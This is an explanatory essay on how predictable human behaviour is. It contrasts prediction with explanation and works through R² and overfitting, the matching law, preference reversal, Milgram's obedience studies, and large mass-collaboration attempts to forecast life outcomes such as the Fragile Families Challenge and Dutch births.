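# How predictable human behaviour is, and whether forecasting it requires explaining it

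## What it means to predict behaviour and what it means to explain it

Psychology has long aimed both to explain why people act as they do and to forecast what they will do. Psychologists have rarely separated the two aims, because they assumed that anyone who understood the causes of an act well enough could also predict it. Yarkoni and Westfall (2017) challenged that assumption in *Choosing Prediction Over Explanation in Psychology*. The dispute is about how well anyone can predict what people do, and whether predicting it requires explaining it. It matters in practice because child protection agencies, courts, schools and hospitals already use statistical forecasts about individuals.

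An outcome is something a person does, or a result of it, that an observer can record, such as a ballot cast, a school grade or a spoken sentence. A mechanism is the internal process that produces the behaviour, such as a habit or a weighing of drawbacks. An explanation must give the causes of a behaviour and cover what would have happened had those causes been different. A prediction, or forecast, is a statement about behaviour that nobody has yet observed, and it can be scored against what then happens. A prediction does not have to identify causes. Del Giudice (2024) states in *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy* that getting the causal relations right is essential to a scientific explanation but usually irrelevant to a prediction.

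### When "is behaviour predictable?" has an answer

Hofman, Sharma and Watts argue in *Prediction and explanation in social systems* (2017) that there is no single answer to how predictable human behaviour is. They cite records of 50,000 mobile phone users who, in any given hour, were at their most-visited location 70% of the time, so a forecast that someone will be there is right about 70% of the time. They place events such as the 2008 financial crisis at the unpredictable extreme. Box-office revenue falls somewhere in between, and forecasting it a week ahead is a very different task from forecasting it a year ahead.

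We can judge how predictable behaviour is once we specify whose behaviour and which act we are forecasting, how far ahead, from what information, and compared with what simple guess. For example, a forecaster might predict whether a woman named Maria will vote next month. She will either vote or not, the wait is short, and her past turnout is a good guide. The forecaster may well be right, but so may anyone who guesses that she will do what she did last time.

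If a forecaster has a 90% chance of correctly naming the party Maria votes for in each of the next ten elections, and the errors are independent, the chance of getting all ten right is only about 35%. But a forecast that she will vote for the same party in most of the ten may be more reliable than a forecast about any one of them, because one-off influences, such as a dislikeable candidate, tend to cancel out over ten elections. Statisticians use the term "aggregation" for this kind of averaging over many occasions or people. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, reason similarly that it should be easier to predict that a teenager will get good grades in most classes than that she will get an A in mathematics.

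Predicting what Maria will say next means looking only a second or two ahead, but she has an enormous number of sentences to choose from. Her voting record is of little use here, and the last remark someone made to her helps far more. If it was "How are you?", then "Fine, thanks" is a reasonable guess. An hour into a conversation, almost any guess at her exact words will fail, though a guess at the topic may be right.

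Even when researchers agree on exactly which act to predict, they can disagree about how predictable it is, because the answer also depends on how they score the forecasts. Hofman and his co-authors took one month of Twitter posts that linked to popular websites and applied one simple model, which used a person's average past performance to forecast how far their posts would spread. They then varied only choices that an analyst could reasonably make. A researcher who kept a subset of the posts and measured how well the model ranked successes above failures could call the forecasts extremely accurate. Another who used all the posts and measured how much of the variation in spread the model accounted for would report that 60% remained unexplained. Martin, Hofman and colleagues had already complained in *Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems* that the predictability of success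 was an open question partly because it "has not been adequately specified".

### Seeing a difference and making one

A neighbour keeps a pair of worn running shoes by her front door. She will probably go for a run this week, and is more likely to do so than the man opposite, who owns none. This prediction relies on an observed difference between the two households, and requires only that owning running shoes and running go together. Suppose the council then leaves a new pair on every doorstep. People had mostly bought running shoes because they liked running, so predictions based on who owns them would become unreliable.

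The council's gift of shoes is an intervention, a deliberate change to a possible cause. Forecasting its result requires knowing how shoes affect running, which is different from how often the two occur together. A trial that gave shoes to randomly chosen households would estimate this effect without showing how the shoes produced it. Knowing that a cause has an effect therefore already provides a limited explanation.

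Prediction from observed differences does not depend on any of this. Del Giudice points out that a variable may help a forecast merely because researchers measured it with less error than competing variables. Explanation can also come without prediction. If a burst pipe keeps Maria at home on polling day, the pipe explains her absence, but nobody could have used it to predict her absence the evening before. Hofman, Sharma and Watts trace some of the confusion to the word "understanding", which people use both for the feeling of having made sense of an event and for success in accounting for regularities, though either can occur without the other.

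A larger group that included Watts, Yarkoni and Athey later tried to bring the two activities together in *Integrating explanation and prediction in computational social science*, which sets out how the approaches differ. The blog post *two cultures* (2024) summarises their scheme as a grid of four kinds of modelling. In the running-shoe example, descriptive modelling records who owns shoes and who runs. Explanatory modelling estimates the effect of giving people shoes. Predictive modelling forecasts who will run next week if conditions stay the same, and can fail when they change. Integrative modelling, the hardest of the four, tries to forecast how much people will run after a gift of shoes that nobody has yet tried in a place like theirs.

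### Scoring a forecast

For outcomes that come in amounts, the usual score is R², the share of variation in an outcome that a model accounts for:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) ÷ (sum of squared errors from always guessing the average)

An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the model does no better than guessing the average. Below 0 it does worse, which can easily happen with people outside the data it was built on. Suppose that guessing the average weekly hours of exercise for everyone gives a mean squared error of 10, and a model reduces this to 8. Its R² is 1 − 8/10, or 0.2, but the typical error has fallen only from about 3.2 hours to about 2.8. A respectable R² can therefore leave a forecast for one person nearly as inaccurate as guessing the average.

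People often report the percentage of correct forecasts for yes-or-no outcomes, but what counts as a good percentage depends on the base rate, meaning how common the outcome is in the group. If 2 people in 100 commit some offence, forecasting that nobody will is 98% accurate but identifies none of the offenders. In a less extreme example from Yarkoni and Westfall, a European consortium (Whelan and colleagues) used behavioural, genetic and brain-imaging data on 692 adolescents to forecast which of them would be binge drinkers two years later, at 16. The forecasts were right up to 70% of the time, compared with 55% by chance. In the example of Jane's phone, the simplest possible guess is already right 70% of the time, so a model that scored 70% would be no improvement.

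The amount by which a forecast beats a very simple method is called its skill. The idea comes from weather forecasting, where the simple method may be to assume that tomorrow will be like today. In the drinking study, smoking at 14 correlated so closely with drinking at 16 (0.75, where 1 is a perfect match) that the consortium had left it out of the model as too powerful a predictor. Yarkoni and Westfall remark that a clinician who simply asked the adolescents whether they smoked would have done almost as well as the model.

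A model's skill depends on which model it is compared with. Cantrell and colleagues calculate skill as the R² of their best procedure minus the R² of a model with a single predictor. Height illustrates this, although it is not a behaviour. Their elaborate procedure used data gathered up to age 9 to predict teenagers' height at 15, with an R² of 0.62. A model using only sex had an R² of 0.33, so the procedure's skill was 0.29. But when the researchers added one hand-picked predictor to the simple model, the child's height at 9 relative to other children, its R² also reached 0.62.

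A low R² is harder to interpret than a low skill score. The model may be poor, or the data may lack something important. The same person may also act differently under the same recorded conditions, which sets a noise ceiling, the highest score any model could reach.

### Fitting old data and forecasting new

All these scores mean something different when a researcher computes them on the same people whose data were used to build the model. Ordinary regression, a standard method in psychology, chooses a weight for each predictor so that the squared errors in the sample are as small as possible. But every sample contains accidents, such as a few people who slept badly, misread a question or happened to be unusual, and the weights are fitted to these as well as to lasting patterns. This is called overfitting, and it makes the weights do worse in other samples, which contain different accidents.

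Yarkoni and Westfall give an example in which a researcher has 50 people and 20 predictors, each of which correlates only 0.1 with the outcome. The fitted model has an average R² of 0.45, which looks like strong prediction. The best possible weights would reach an R² of only 0.07 in the whole population. When the researcher applies the fitted weights to new people, the average R² is 0.02.

A regression with 20 weights and only 50 people would have an average R² of 20/49, or about 0.41, even if the predictors were pure noise. That is nearly as high as the 0.45 the researcher found.

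Two details of the example need correcting, though neither correction improves the researcher's result. Yarkoni and Westfall describe the predictors as uncorrelated with one another, but 20 such predictors would give a true R² of 20 × 0.1², or 0.20. The published figures fit predictors that correlate at about 0.1 with one another. The 0.02 looks like the squared correlation between forecasts and outcomes, which cannot fall below zero however bad the forecasts are. Poldrack, Huckins and Varoquaux (2020), in *Establishment of Best Practices for Evidence for Prediction*, advise computing R² from squared errors instead, as in the formula above. On that measure the score for new people would be roughly −0.6, meaning that guessing the average for everyone would have been much more accurate.

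Overfitting is a problem when samples are small, effects are weak and predictors are many. Yarkoni and Westfall find little of it with 200 people and five predictors that each correlate 0.4 with the outcome, where they put the three figures at 0.32, 0.31 and 0.30. A researcher can check for overfitting with an out-of-sample test, which scores the model on data that were not used to build it. When new data are hard to obtain, the researcher can cross-validate with existing data by dividing the sample into, say, five parts, building the model on four, scoring it on the fifth, and rotating until each part has served once as the test. The rotation matters because a single split can mislead. In an illustration in *Text Psychometrics* by Low, Mair and colleagues (2026), the same model scores an R² of 0.22 or 0.13 depending on which people the researcher holds back.

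Good predictions on held-back data from the same survey and year don't show whether the pattern will still hold in a later year or after someone intervenes, because the people in that data resemble those the model learned from.

### What "predicts" means in a title

Hundreds of psychology articles have the word "predict" in their titles. One that Yarkoni and Westfall quote reports that "impulsivity predicts problem gambling" among poor adolescent boys. Usually the researchers fitted a model to one set of people and reported how closely it matched those same people, or reported only that an association was statistically significant. A reader outside the field would suppose that they had made forecasts and checked them. Psychologists commonly call such results prediction, as Low and colleagues note, while machine-learning researchers keep the word for tests on data not used to fit the model.

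The stricter practice appears to have been rare. In *How prevalent is overfitting of regression models?*, Dalicandro, Harder and colleagues (2021) examined 96 articles published in three journals in 2019 that used regression or closely related models. Only 20 included any form of cross-validation, and 4 mentioned overfitting. Three journals are a small sample, and testing a causal hypothesis may not require forecasting anything. Still, a reader who took "predicts" in such articles to mean a successful forecast would usually have had no evidence for it.

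The word "predict" can also mislead readers into inferring a cause. *Hedges, mottes, and baileys*, a 2023 experiment, cites work by Haber and colleagues in which at least half of reviewers thought that "predict" suggested a causal link. So a title like "X predicts Y" may lead some readers to expect a forecast and others to infer a cause, when the study found only that X and Y were correlated in one group of people.

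### Four positions

One position in the dispute is that behaviour is lawful, so anyone who knew all the conditions acting on a person could predict what that person would do. Another is that individual lives are mostly unpredictable, even to researchers with years of detailed records and modern methods.

The remaining two views concern what a science of behaviour should do first, and a psychologist could combine either of them with either view of predictability. Those who put forecasting first, including Yarkoni and Westfall, hold that accurate forecasts are more valuable than elegant theories of mechanism that forecast little. Those who put explanation first reply that no one can predict what people will do once circumstances change without knowing the causes of their behaviour.

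## The view that behaviour is lawful once its conditions are known

The best-known defenders of this view are the behaviourists, whose school dominated American psychology for much of the first half of the twentieth century. John B. Watson launched it in 1913 with the article *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views It*, which gave the field the theoretical goal of "the prediction and control of behavior". Watson wanted psychologists to stop asking people to describe their own minds and instead record what people did and what had happened to them beforehand.

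B. F. Skinner, the leading behaviourist of the next generation, accepted that people have thoughts and feelings but argued in *Science and Human Behavior* (1953) that a science of behaviour can do without them. In one of his examples, someone goes without water, becomes thirsty and drinks. If going without water reliably produces thirst, and thirst reliably produces drinking, then a psychologist who knows how long the person has gone without water can forecast the drinking without mentioning thirst. Knowing about the thirst doesn't help the psychologist control the drinking either, because the only way to change thirst is to change something outside it, such as the supply of water.

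Skinner was rejecting mechanisms here but not explanations. Saying that a man drank because he had gone without water is still an explanation, because it implies that he would not have drunk otherwise. But the argument assumes that the psychologist knows the man's history. Nobody has a full record of a stranger's past, while asking him whether he is thirsty takes a second. His answer may summarise that unrecorded history well, and if so it improves the forecast.

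Two commenters in an online discussion of behaviourism took up the same dispute. The first argued that people seem unpredictable only because a vast number of unknown variables act on them at once, and that their behaviour becomes highly predictable in a controlled experiment. He cited behaviourist models of choice that account for about 95% of the variance in experiments and that predicted a surprising effect called preference reversal. He added that physicists can't say when the next earthquake will come, yet nobody concludes from this that physics fails at predicting motion.

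The second commenter replied that we can infer nothing about behaviour at large from success with controlled behaviour. We have no idea what people in the street will do next, or what story someone will write if we ask for one. Astronomers, by contrast, forecast the positions of the planets without controlling anything.

### The matching law

The 95% figure refers mainly to the matching law, which Richard Herrnstein proposed in 1961 after an experiment with three pigeons. Klapes (2020), in *Predicting and Testing a Contemporary Quantitative Model of Punishment*, describes the set-up. Each pigeon could peck either of two keys for grain. After paying out, a key became ready again following an unpredictable wait, and the next peck on it collected the grain. (Psychologists call this a variable-interval schedule.) In one condition the waits averaged 2.25 minutes on one key and 4.5 minutes on the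 other. The pigeons divided their pecks between the keys in roughly the proportion in which they got grain from them:

B₁ / (B₁ + B₂) = R₁ / (R₁ + R₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the numbers of pecks on the two keys, and R₁ and R₂ are the numbers of rewards collected from them. If one key yields 40 rewards an hour and the other 20, the law predicts that 40/60 of the pecks, or 67%, will be on the first key and 33% on the second.

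The equation can be rearranged as R₁/B₁ = R₂/B₂, so the average peck yields the same reward on either key. In *Rational Choice Theory*, Herrnstein argued that choices settle at this point even where another division would yield more. On variable-interval schedules, the animal loses little by matching. A reward, once available, stays available, so an occasional visit to the poorer key is worthwhile. These are also the schedules on which researchers consistently find matching, as *Matching Behavior as a Tradeoff Between Reward Maximization and Demands* points out.

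Later experiments showed that animals usually favour the richer key somewhat less than the strict law requires. Psychologists therefore adopted a generalised version:

log(B₁/B₂) = a·log(R₁/R₂) + log b

The number a measures sensitivity to the difference in rewards, and b measures bias towards one option for some other reason, such as better grain. Animals typically have an a of about 0.8, with an R² of at least 0.9, according to *Within-Session Matching Analyses to Quantify the Effects of Individualized Preferred Interactions*. If one option gives 40 rewards an hour and the other gives 20, with no bias (b = 1) and a = 0.8, the ratio of responses is 2 to the power 0.8, or 1.74, so 63.5% of responses go to the first option and 36.5% to the second.

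The generalised law fits better than the strict law, but it needs values for a and b, which researchers usually estimate from the same animal's behaviour. So unlike the strict law, it usually can't forecast the split for an animal that nobody has yet observed.

### How closely people follow it

People match too, according to the research reviewed in *Choice, matching, and human behavior* (Pierce and Epling, 1983). Pierce and Epling found strong support for the generalised equation, but noted that most studies had not checked the strict equation for each person separately.

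Dallery and colleagues did study individuals, in *A test of the formal and modern theories of matching* (2005). Six people pressed a lever for money on five pairs of variable-interval schedules, and the experimenters changed the size of the reward on one side from session to session. Equations from the older, purely mathematical theory and from a modern one with terms for bias and sensitivity both accounted for a high percentage of the variance. But only the older equations erred systematically. They tended to overestimate pressing where they predicted a lot of it and underestimate it where they predicted little, which showed that the older theory was wrong despite its high R².

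In a larger experiment, Klapes and colleagues (2020) gave 27 people nine pairs of schedules each in a single 37-minute session. The generalised law fitted with a median R² of 0.94, and the median sensitivity was 0.67. In a card-choosing task, *Inferring reward prediction errors in patients with schizophrenia* reports a sensitivity of only 0.37 for the healthy comparison group, with an R² of 0.80. For rewards of 40 and 20 an hour, a sensitivity of 0.67 implies a split of about 61 to 39, and 0.37 implies about 56 to 44. So a forecaster can't safely use the sensitivity from one task in another. Some changes to a task may matter little, though. González, Buriticá and dos Santos (2026), in *Effect of Required Response Force Using a Pedaling Task*, found no reliable difference in sensitivity when people had to pedal harder for their rewards, but they tested only five people.

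Kollins, Newland and Critchfield (1997), in *Human sensitivity to reinforcement in operant choice*, reanalysed 311 data sets from 25 studies and confirmed that people often depart from the law's predictions. They attributed much of the difference between people and animals to the studies' methods. Derenne and Baron (1999), commenting on that review in *Human sensitivity to reinforcement*, noted that people also differed more from one another than animals did. They were surprised that human sensitivity was lower in more controlled studies, such as those in laboratories. If unknown variables alone explained the departures from the law, people should follow it most closely in the laboratory.

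Other researchers have looked for matching in conversation. *Deviancy training in male adolescent friendships* analyses videotapes of 186 boys aged 13 and 14 talking with friends, and finds that talk about breaking rules rose in line with the friends' positive reactions. McDowell and Caron (2010), in *Matching in an Undisturbed Natural Human Environment*, found that matching equations described the talk of 210 boys at risk of delinquency well. No experimenter controlled the friends' reactions in either study, so the friends' laughter may have encouraged the talk about rule-breaking, or they may have laughed only because the talk was funny.

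Simon and Baum (2017), in *Allocation of speech in conversation*, raise the further problem that the match may have been unavoidable. Suppose a friend reacts to 30% of a boy's remarks, whatever they are about. If the boy makes 100 remarks about breaking rules and 200 about other things, he gets 30 reactions to the first kind and 60 to the second. The ratio of reactions would equal the ratio of remarks however he divided his talk, so the equation holds here by arithmetic and is not evidence about the boy's behaviour.

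An experimenter can avoid this by deciding when approval comes. In a widely cited 1974 experiment, Conger and Killeen had each participant talk with two people who were secretly working for the experimenters and who expressed agreement at different rates. Participants' talk roughly followed the agreement. But Simon and Baum point out that four of the five participants experienced only one pair of rates and its reverse. That gives two points on a graph, and a straight line fits any two points perfectly.

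Simon and Baum ran a longer version with nine German speakers, who each attended two 90-minute sessions. On average, the rate of approval accounted for 30% of the variation in how a participant divided their talk in one condition, and 11% in the other, where approval required eye contact. Participants tended to talk more to whichever partner said less, perhaps out of courtesy. The first commenter had said that behaviourists could forecast talk at a dinner table.

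### What "95% of the variance" measures

The median of 0.94 that Klapes and colleagues found is close to the commenter's 95%, so his figure is realistic for simple laboratory choices. The median also reflects how well the equation fits individuals, because the researchers fitted it to each person separately. Overfitting can explain little of this high median, because a line fitted to nine points of noise would have an average R² of only about 0.13.

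Still, the 0.94 comes from fitting the equation, not from an out-of-sample test. Such a test would estimate a and b from eight of a person's schedules and forecast the ninth, and the forecast might well succeed. But the equation uses the rewards people collected, which depend partly on their choices and aren't known until the session ends. A real forecast would have to use the reward rates the experimenter had programmed.

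Each point on the graph also sums up about four minutes of pressing. Suppose the law correctly predicts that someone will make exactly 63.5% of their presses on the left. If we know nothing else about the order of the presses, our best forecast of the next one is "left", and it will be wrong more than a third of the time. The law can therefore be nearly perfect at predicting how people divide their behaviour over a period while leaving single acts uncertain.

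Experimenters also affect the R² through their choice of schedules. If they vary the rewards widely and hold everything else constant, rewards will account for most of the variation in behaviour. At home, the rewards for reading and watching television may hardly change from one evening to the next, while tiredness, visitors and the weather vary. The same law would then account for much less of the variation in what a person does, even if it were just as true.

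### Preference reversal

The first commenter was on firmer ground with preference reversal, because there behaviourists derived a result and then went looking for it. Their models of choice imply that a reward loses value with delay, quickly at first and then more slowly. The usual formula, which James Mazur proposed in the 1980s, is:

V = A / (1 + kD)

V is the present value of the reward, A its amount, D the delay, and k a number that is higher for more impatient people. Take someone with a k of 0.1 a day who must choose between 50 dollars today and 100 dollars in 20 days. The 50 dollars are worth 50, and the 100 are worth 100/(1 + 2), or 33.3, so this person takes the 50. Now add the same wait to both:

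| Wait added to both rewards | Value of the 50 | Value of the 100, 20 days later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 33.3 |
| 10 days | 25 | 25 |
| 30 days | 12.5 | 16.7 |

With 30 days added to both waits, the person prefers the 100. As time passes, the preference reverses when the smaller reward is 10 days away. Economists usually assume that rewards lose a fixed percentage of their value for each day of waiting. Under that assumption, adding the same wait to both rewards shrinks their values by the same factor, so the preference never reverses.

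Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green tested the idea on pigeons in 1972, using an earlier formula of similar shape. The birds preferred two seconds of grain at once to four seconds after a four-second delay. When they had to commit further in advance, they shifted towards the larger reward. Kris Kirby and Herrnstein offered people real rewards and reported in 1995 that 34 of 36 reversed their preference as the rewards drew nearer.

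The commenter exaggerated in calling the effect previously unnoticed, since the economist Robert Strotz had analysed it in 1955. A reversal also does not confirm this exact formula, because other curves that fall steeply and then flatten would produce one too. But the behaviourists correctly forecast the direction of a change in choice for nearly everyone in the human study, without needing an account of what goes on inside a person who is waiting. To forecast the day a particular person will switch, we would need to know that person's k and assume that it stays the same.

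### Obedience that experts did not foresee

Stanley Milgram, a social psychologist but not a behaviourist, produced the most famous example of regular behaviour under controlled conditions. In his experiments at Yale in 1961 and 1962, an experimenter ordered participants to give a man electric shocks whenever he made a mistake in a memory test. The shocks rose in 30 steps from 15 to 450 volts. The man was an actor and received none. In the version Milgram published first, 26 of 40 participants (65%) continued to 450 volts.

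Milgram had described the experiment to 14 psychology students at Yale. Their guesses of how many participants would go to the end averaged about 1%, and none was above 3%. He also asked some 40 psychiatrists about a version in which the man can be heard protesting and demanding to be let out. They expected about 0.1% of participants to give the highest shock, but 62.5% did.

Obedience varied greatly with the conditions. It fell to 40% when the man sat in the same room and to 30% when participants had to force his hand onto a metal plate. About a fifth obeyed to the end when the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, and 10% did when two supposed fellow participants refused to go on. When someone else threw the switch and the participant only helped, 92.5% continued to the end.

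These results partly support the behaviourist. The participants' situation made a large difference to whether they obeyed, and experts who relied on their impressions of people's characters were far off. But Milgram found each rate by running the experiment, not by forecasting it from a law. In 2014, Haslam, Loughnan and Perry pooled 21 of the conditions and identified eight features that affected obedience, including how directive the experimenter was and how close the victim was. They had tried 14 features on those same 21 conditions, so their list needs testing on new conditions. A rate of 65% is also little help in predicting what a given participant will do. If we forecast that each will obey, we will be wrong for 35 in every 100.

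Critics have also questioned what the conditions were. Gina Perry, a psychologist who studied the recordings, found that the experimenter often departed from his script to press people who wanted to stop. In Milgram's follow-up survey, only 56% of participants said they had fully believed that the shocks were painful. Perry and colleagues reported in 2020 that those who believed it were more likely to refuse. If so, a description of the conditions is incomplete without each participant's beliefs, because people who heard the same orders in the same room tended to act differently depending on whether they thought the shocks were painful. Skinner would answer that each person's past caused their belief, but nobody had a record of those causes.

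The later replications stopped early for ethical reasons. Jerry Burger's 2009 replication ended once participants had reached 150 volts and shown whether they would continue. 
In it, 70% were ready to continue, compared with 82.5% who did so at that point in Milgram's version. In Poland, Dariusz Doliński and colleagues reported in 2017 that 90% of 80 participants pressed the last of ten buttons, which corresponded to 150 volts. A forecast based on Milgram's figures half a century later would have been much closer than the psychiatrists' forecast was.

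### Instructions, and the charge that control guarantees success

People's beliefs also matter in much simpler experiments. In 1966 Kaufman, Baron and Kopp put people on the same variable-interval schedule but told some of them, falsely, that it worked differently. The instructions had more influence than the schedule. People told that rewards depended on the number of responses responded much faster than those told that rewards came at fixed times.

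People can behave more like animals when nobody has instructed them. Matthews, Shimoff and colleagues (1977), in *Uninstructed human responding*, trained students to press a telegraph key by rewarding closer and closer approximations to a press, without telling them to press it. The students then pressed faster when rewards depended on the number of presses than when they depended on time, as pigeons do. But people can also instruct themselves. Shimoff, Matthews and Catania (1986), in *Human Operant Performance*, interrupted students' button-pressing to have them write down guesses about the reward schedules. They used the term "pseudosensitivity" for behaviour that seems to follow the rewards but follows a rule the person has put into words. If the schedule changes but the rule doesn't, the person may carry on as before.

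Instructions can lead people to follow the matching law as well as to depart from it. Takahashi and colleagues (1986), in *Human concurrent performances*, found that adults needed instructions, signals and practice on single schedules before their choices followed the law. Madden, Chase and Joyce (1998), in *Making sense of sensitivity in the human operant literature*, warn against concluding too quickly that people obey different laws from animals. Their reason is that psychologists call behaviour "insensitive" after making either of two different comparisons, one between species and one within the same person.

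A behaviourist can fairly reply that an instruction is one more condition. But to forecast its effect, an experimenter must know how the listener will understand it and whether the listener will believe it. Unlike rewards, which an experimenter can count, these are much closer to the inner states that Skinner hoped to leave out.

The second commenter was wrong that controlled behaviour is predictable by definition, because control often fails to produce the expected regularity. Simon and Baum controlled approval and found almost no matching. *Large-N Rat Data Enables Phenotyping of Risky Decision-Making* reports that the matching law described only a very small subset of rats on a laboratory gambling task, with an R² of 0.39 for uninjured animals as a group. Matching is therefore an empirical finding when it does appear. It is also a result about intervention, since the experimenter sets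 the rewards.

But he was right that experimenters make forecasting easier before anyone chooses. They offer two keys and one kind of reward, and take away the telephone and most other reasons to do something else. A forecast of how a person will divide an hour between the two keys can therefore go wrong in far fewer ways than a forecast of how the same person will spend a free Saturday. The experimenter has removed most of the sources of error without learning how they work.

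The first commenter answered that the only possible reason people are unpredictable outside the laboratory is ignorance of the variables. No failed forecast could count against this claim, because he could always blame an unmeasured variable. His opponent mentioned another possible reason, that some physical events are truly random and affect what people do. A testable version of the claim would be that forecasts of ordinary life keep improving as researchers record more of its conditions. Teams that have followed thousands of families for years can check this.

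## The view that individual lives mostly escape prediction

Much of the recent evidence for this view comes from sociologists who study how lives unfold. They claim that modern methods, even with years of detailed records, can't account for most of the differences between people's later lives, though few of them claim that a person's future is completely unpredictable. Some philosophers go further and argue that certain forecasts of human action would fail however much the forecaster knew.

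### Hundreds of outcomes at age 15

Cantrell and colleagues published the broadest test of the sociologists' claim in October 2026. They used the Future of Families and Child Wellbeing Study, which has followed children born in large American cities around 2000. Interviewers questioned parents, carers and teachers, tested the children, and from age 9 questioned them as well. The researchers used more than 15,000 variables recorded from birth to age 9 to try to forecast 484 outcomes at age 15, including household income, school suspensions and how many school days a week the teenager ate breakfast.

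For each outcome, their program trained up to 15,160 models, using 17 types of method that ranged from simple regression to neural networks. It chose the model that was most accurate on one set of families and scored it on another. Scoring it on the first set would have overstated its accuracy, because the best of so many models on any one sample is likely to fit that sample partly by luck.

The median R² was 0.03, which means the typical error was only about 1.5% smaller than the error from guessing the average for everyone. For 31% of outcomes, the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. The median skill over a regression on a single, automatically chosen variable was 0.01, and the share of outcomes for which that regression did better than the full procedure was also 31%. Even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median R² was 0.35, the median of this skill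 was 0.06.

A few outcomes were much easier to forecast:

| Outcome at age 15 | R² of the chosen model | R² of a single variable |
|---|---|---|
| Main carer is married to the child's other biological parent | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Teenager's height | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Teenager's body mass index | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Household income | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Main carer has ever smoked regularly | 0.47 | 0.37 |

Most of these are physical traits or facts that change slowly. For example, a mother who had ever smoked regularly by the time her child was 9 would still have done so when the child was 15. Outcomes about the teenager alone had a median R² of 0.02, compared with 0.11 for outcomes about a parent alone. This gap remained among outcomes that the study had never measured earlier, so it does not seem to be only because the study had asked parents many of the same questions before. Scores that combined several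 answers were somewhat more predictable than single answers, as one would expect.

Cantrell and her co-authors admit several limits. A researcher working on one outcome might do better by tailoring the model to it. They did not try some newer methods, such as TabPFN, a model trained in advance on many kinds of tables. They forecast six years ahead, whereas social services often need forecasts for the next few weeks or months. They had only 2,121 families, because they are keeping the other half of the sample for a final check. Their test was also easier than real use in one respect, because they did not try the models on children born in later years.

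The median also depends on which questions the survey included. The 484 outcomes include an interviewer's impression of whether the home was dark inside, which has little to do with how anyone behaves. Asking teenagers where they would sleep that night would have produced much more predictable answers.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

An earlier competition on the same families had similar results, which suggests that the automated procedure did not cause the poor predictions. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes how 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades and grit (persistence), the household's material hardship and eviction, and the main carer's job loss and participation in job training. The teams received 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, plus the outcomes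 for half of the families, and had to predict the rest.

The best entries reached an R² of about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A regression with four variables chosen by an expert did almost as well. It used the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status when the child was born, plus a measure of the outcome, or a close proxy for it, at age 9.

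Forecasts based on nearly 13,000 variables were only slightly better than those based on four, which is some evidence against the idea that forecasts keep improving as researchers record more conditions. But each team had only about 2,100 families to learn from, too few to work out how most of those variables relate to a child's grades.

The teams used very different methods, yet their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, so combining them helped little. All the teams tended to be wrong about the same families, usually those with unusual outcomes, such as a child with very high or very low grades or a household that had lost its home. These are often the families that an agency would most want to find in advance.

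The results were awkward for researchers who had published more than 750 articles using the same data. Salganik and his co-authors suggest that the field may understand these lives poorly, that understanding may not require prediction, or that existing theories may be correct but not explain why lives are so hard to predict. One co-author, Sara McLanahan, told Princeton SPIA (2020), the university's school of public affairs, that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or the theories are missing important variables, and that it was too early to know which.

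### Births in the Netherlands

A later competition removed the problem of small samples. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes how 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. They first used a survey of 1,382 people. A smaller group then used government registers covering about 6 million people, with records going back to 1995.

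The best register model identified 64% of the people who went on to have a child, and 55% of the people it predicted would have a child did. The best survey model identified 66%, and 91% of its predictions of a child were right. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, combines the two percentages by taking their harmonic mean. It is 0.59 for the register model and 0.76 for the survey model.

Births were more common in the survey sample (22%) than in the registers (15%), which raises the survey model's F1 score. When the organisers made the two rates equal, the survey model still scored 0.63. They also ran both models on the same people, and the register model made larger errors.

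The survey's great advantage was that it asked people whether and when they intended to have children. A model that used only the answer to this question scored 0.64, and most of the competitors' survey models did no better. When the organisers removed people's intentions from two of the leading models, the scores fell substantially. As with the thirsty man in Skinner's example, asking people was an easy way to learn something the records did not contain.

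Larger training sets and newer methods did little to improve predictions. The accuracy of the best register model barely rose once it was trained on more than about 100,000 people. A transformer (the type of neural network behind today's chatbots) trained on sequences of life events scored 0.57, as did a large language model given each life as text. An older method based on decision trees scored highest, at 0.59.

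The best model predicted who would have a child up to three years ahead. It missed a third of the people who had one, but it was right about 91% of the people it picked, so this part of life did not mostly escape prediction. The survey's test group contained only 395 people, and the plausible range for the F1 score runs from 0.68 to 0.83.

### Personality traits and single acts

Psychologists had a similar argument about personality half a century earlier. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel argued that people's behaviour varies too much between situations for broad traits, such as conscientiousness, to forecast it well. According to *The Person-Situation Debate*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter, the case rested on the claim that correlations between personality and behaviour seldom exceed 0.30, or at most 0.40. With a correlation of 0.30, a trait score would account for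 about 9% of the variation in what people do on a given occasion (R² = 0.09).

Mischel (2004), in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*, describes a 1929 study that found even less consistency. Theodore Newcomb observed 51 boys in 21 situations at a summer camp and recorded behaviour such as how much each boy talked at meals and how often he played alone. If some boys were more outgoing than others, the boys who talked most at meals should also have played alone least. But the average correlation across situations was about 0.14.

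Defenders of traits replied that a trait describes how someone acts in general, and that a person's average over many occasions is easier to predict than a single act. They also denied that 0.40 is small. If half the members of a group will do something and half won't, a correlation of 0.40 means that about 70% of forecasts will be correct, compared with 50% by guessing. The psychologists David Funder and Daniel Ozer applied the same measure to famous experiments on the power of situations. In Milgram's obedience experiments, the effect of the victim's isolation was equivalent to a correlation of 0.42, and the effect of the experimenter's closeness was equivalent to 0.36. In a later review, the typical effect in social psychology was a correlation of 0.21.

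So personality seems to matter about as much as the situation does. That is a good defence of personality research, but it is little help in forecasting a single act, because a correlation of 0.42 accounts for less than a fifth of the variation.

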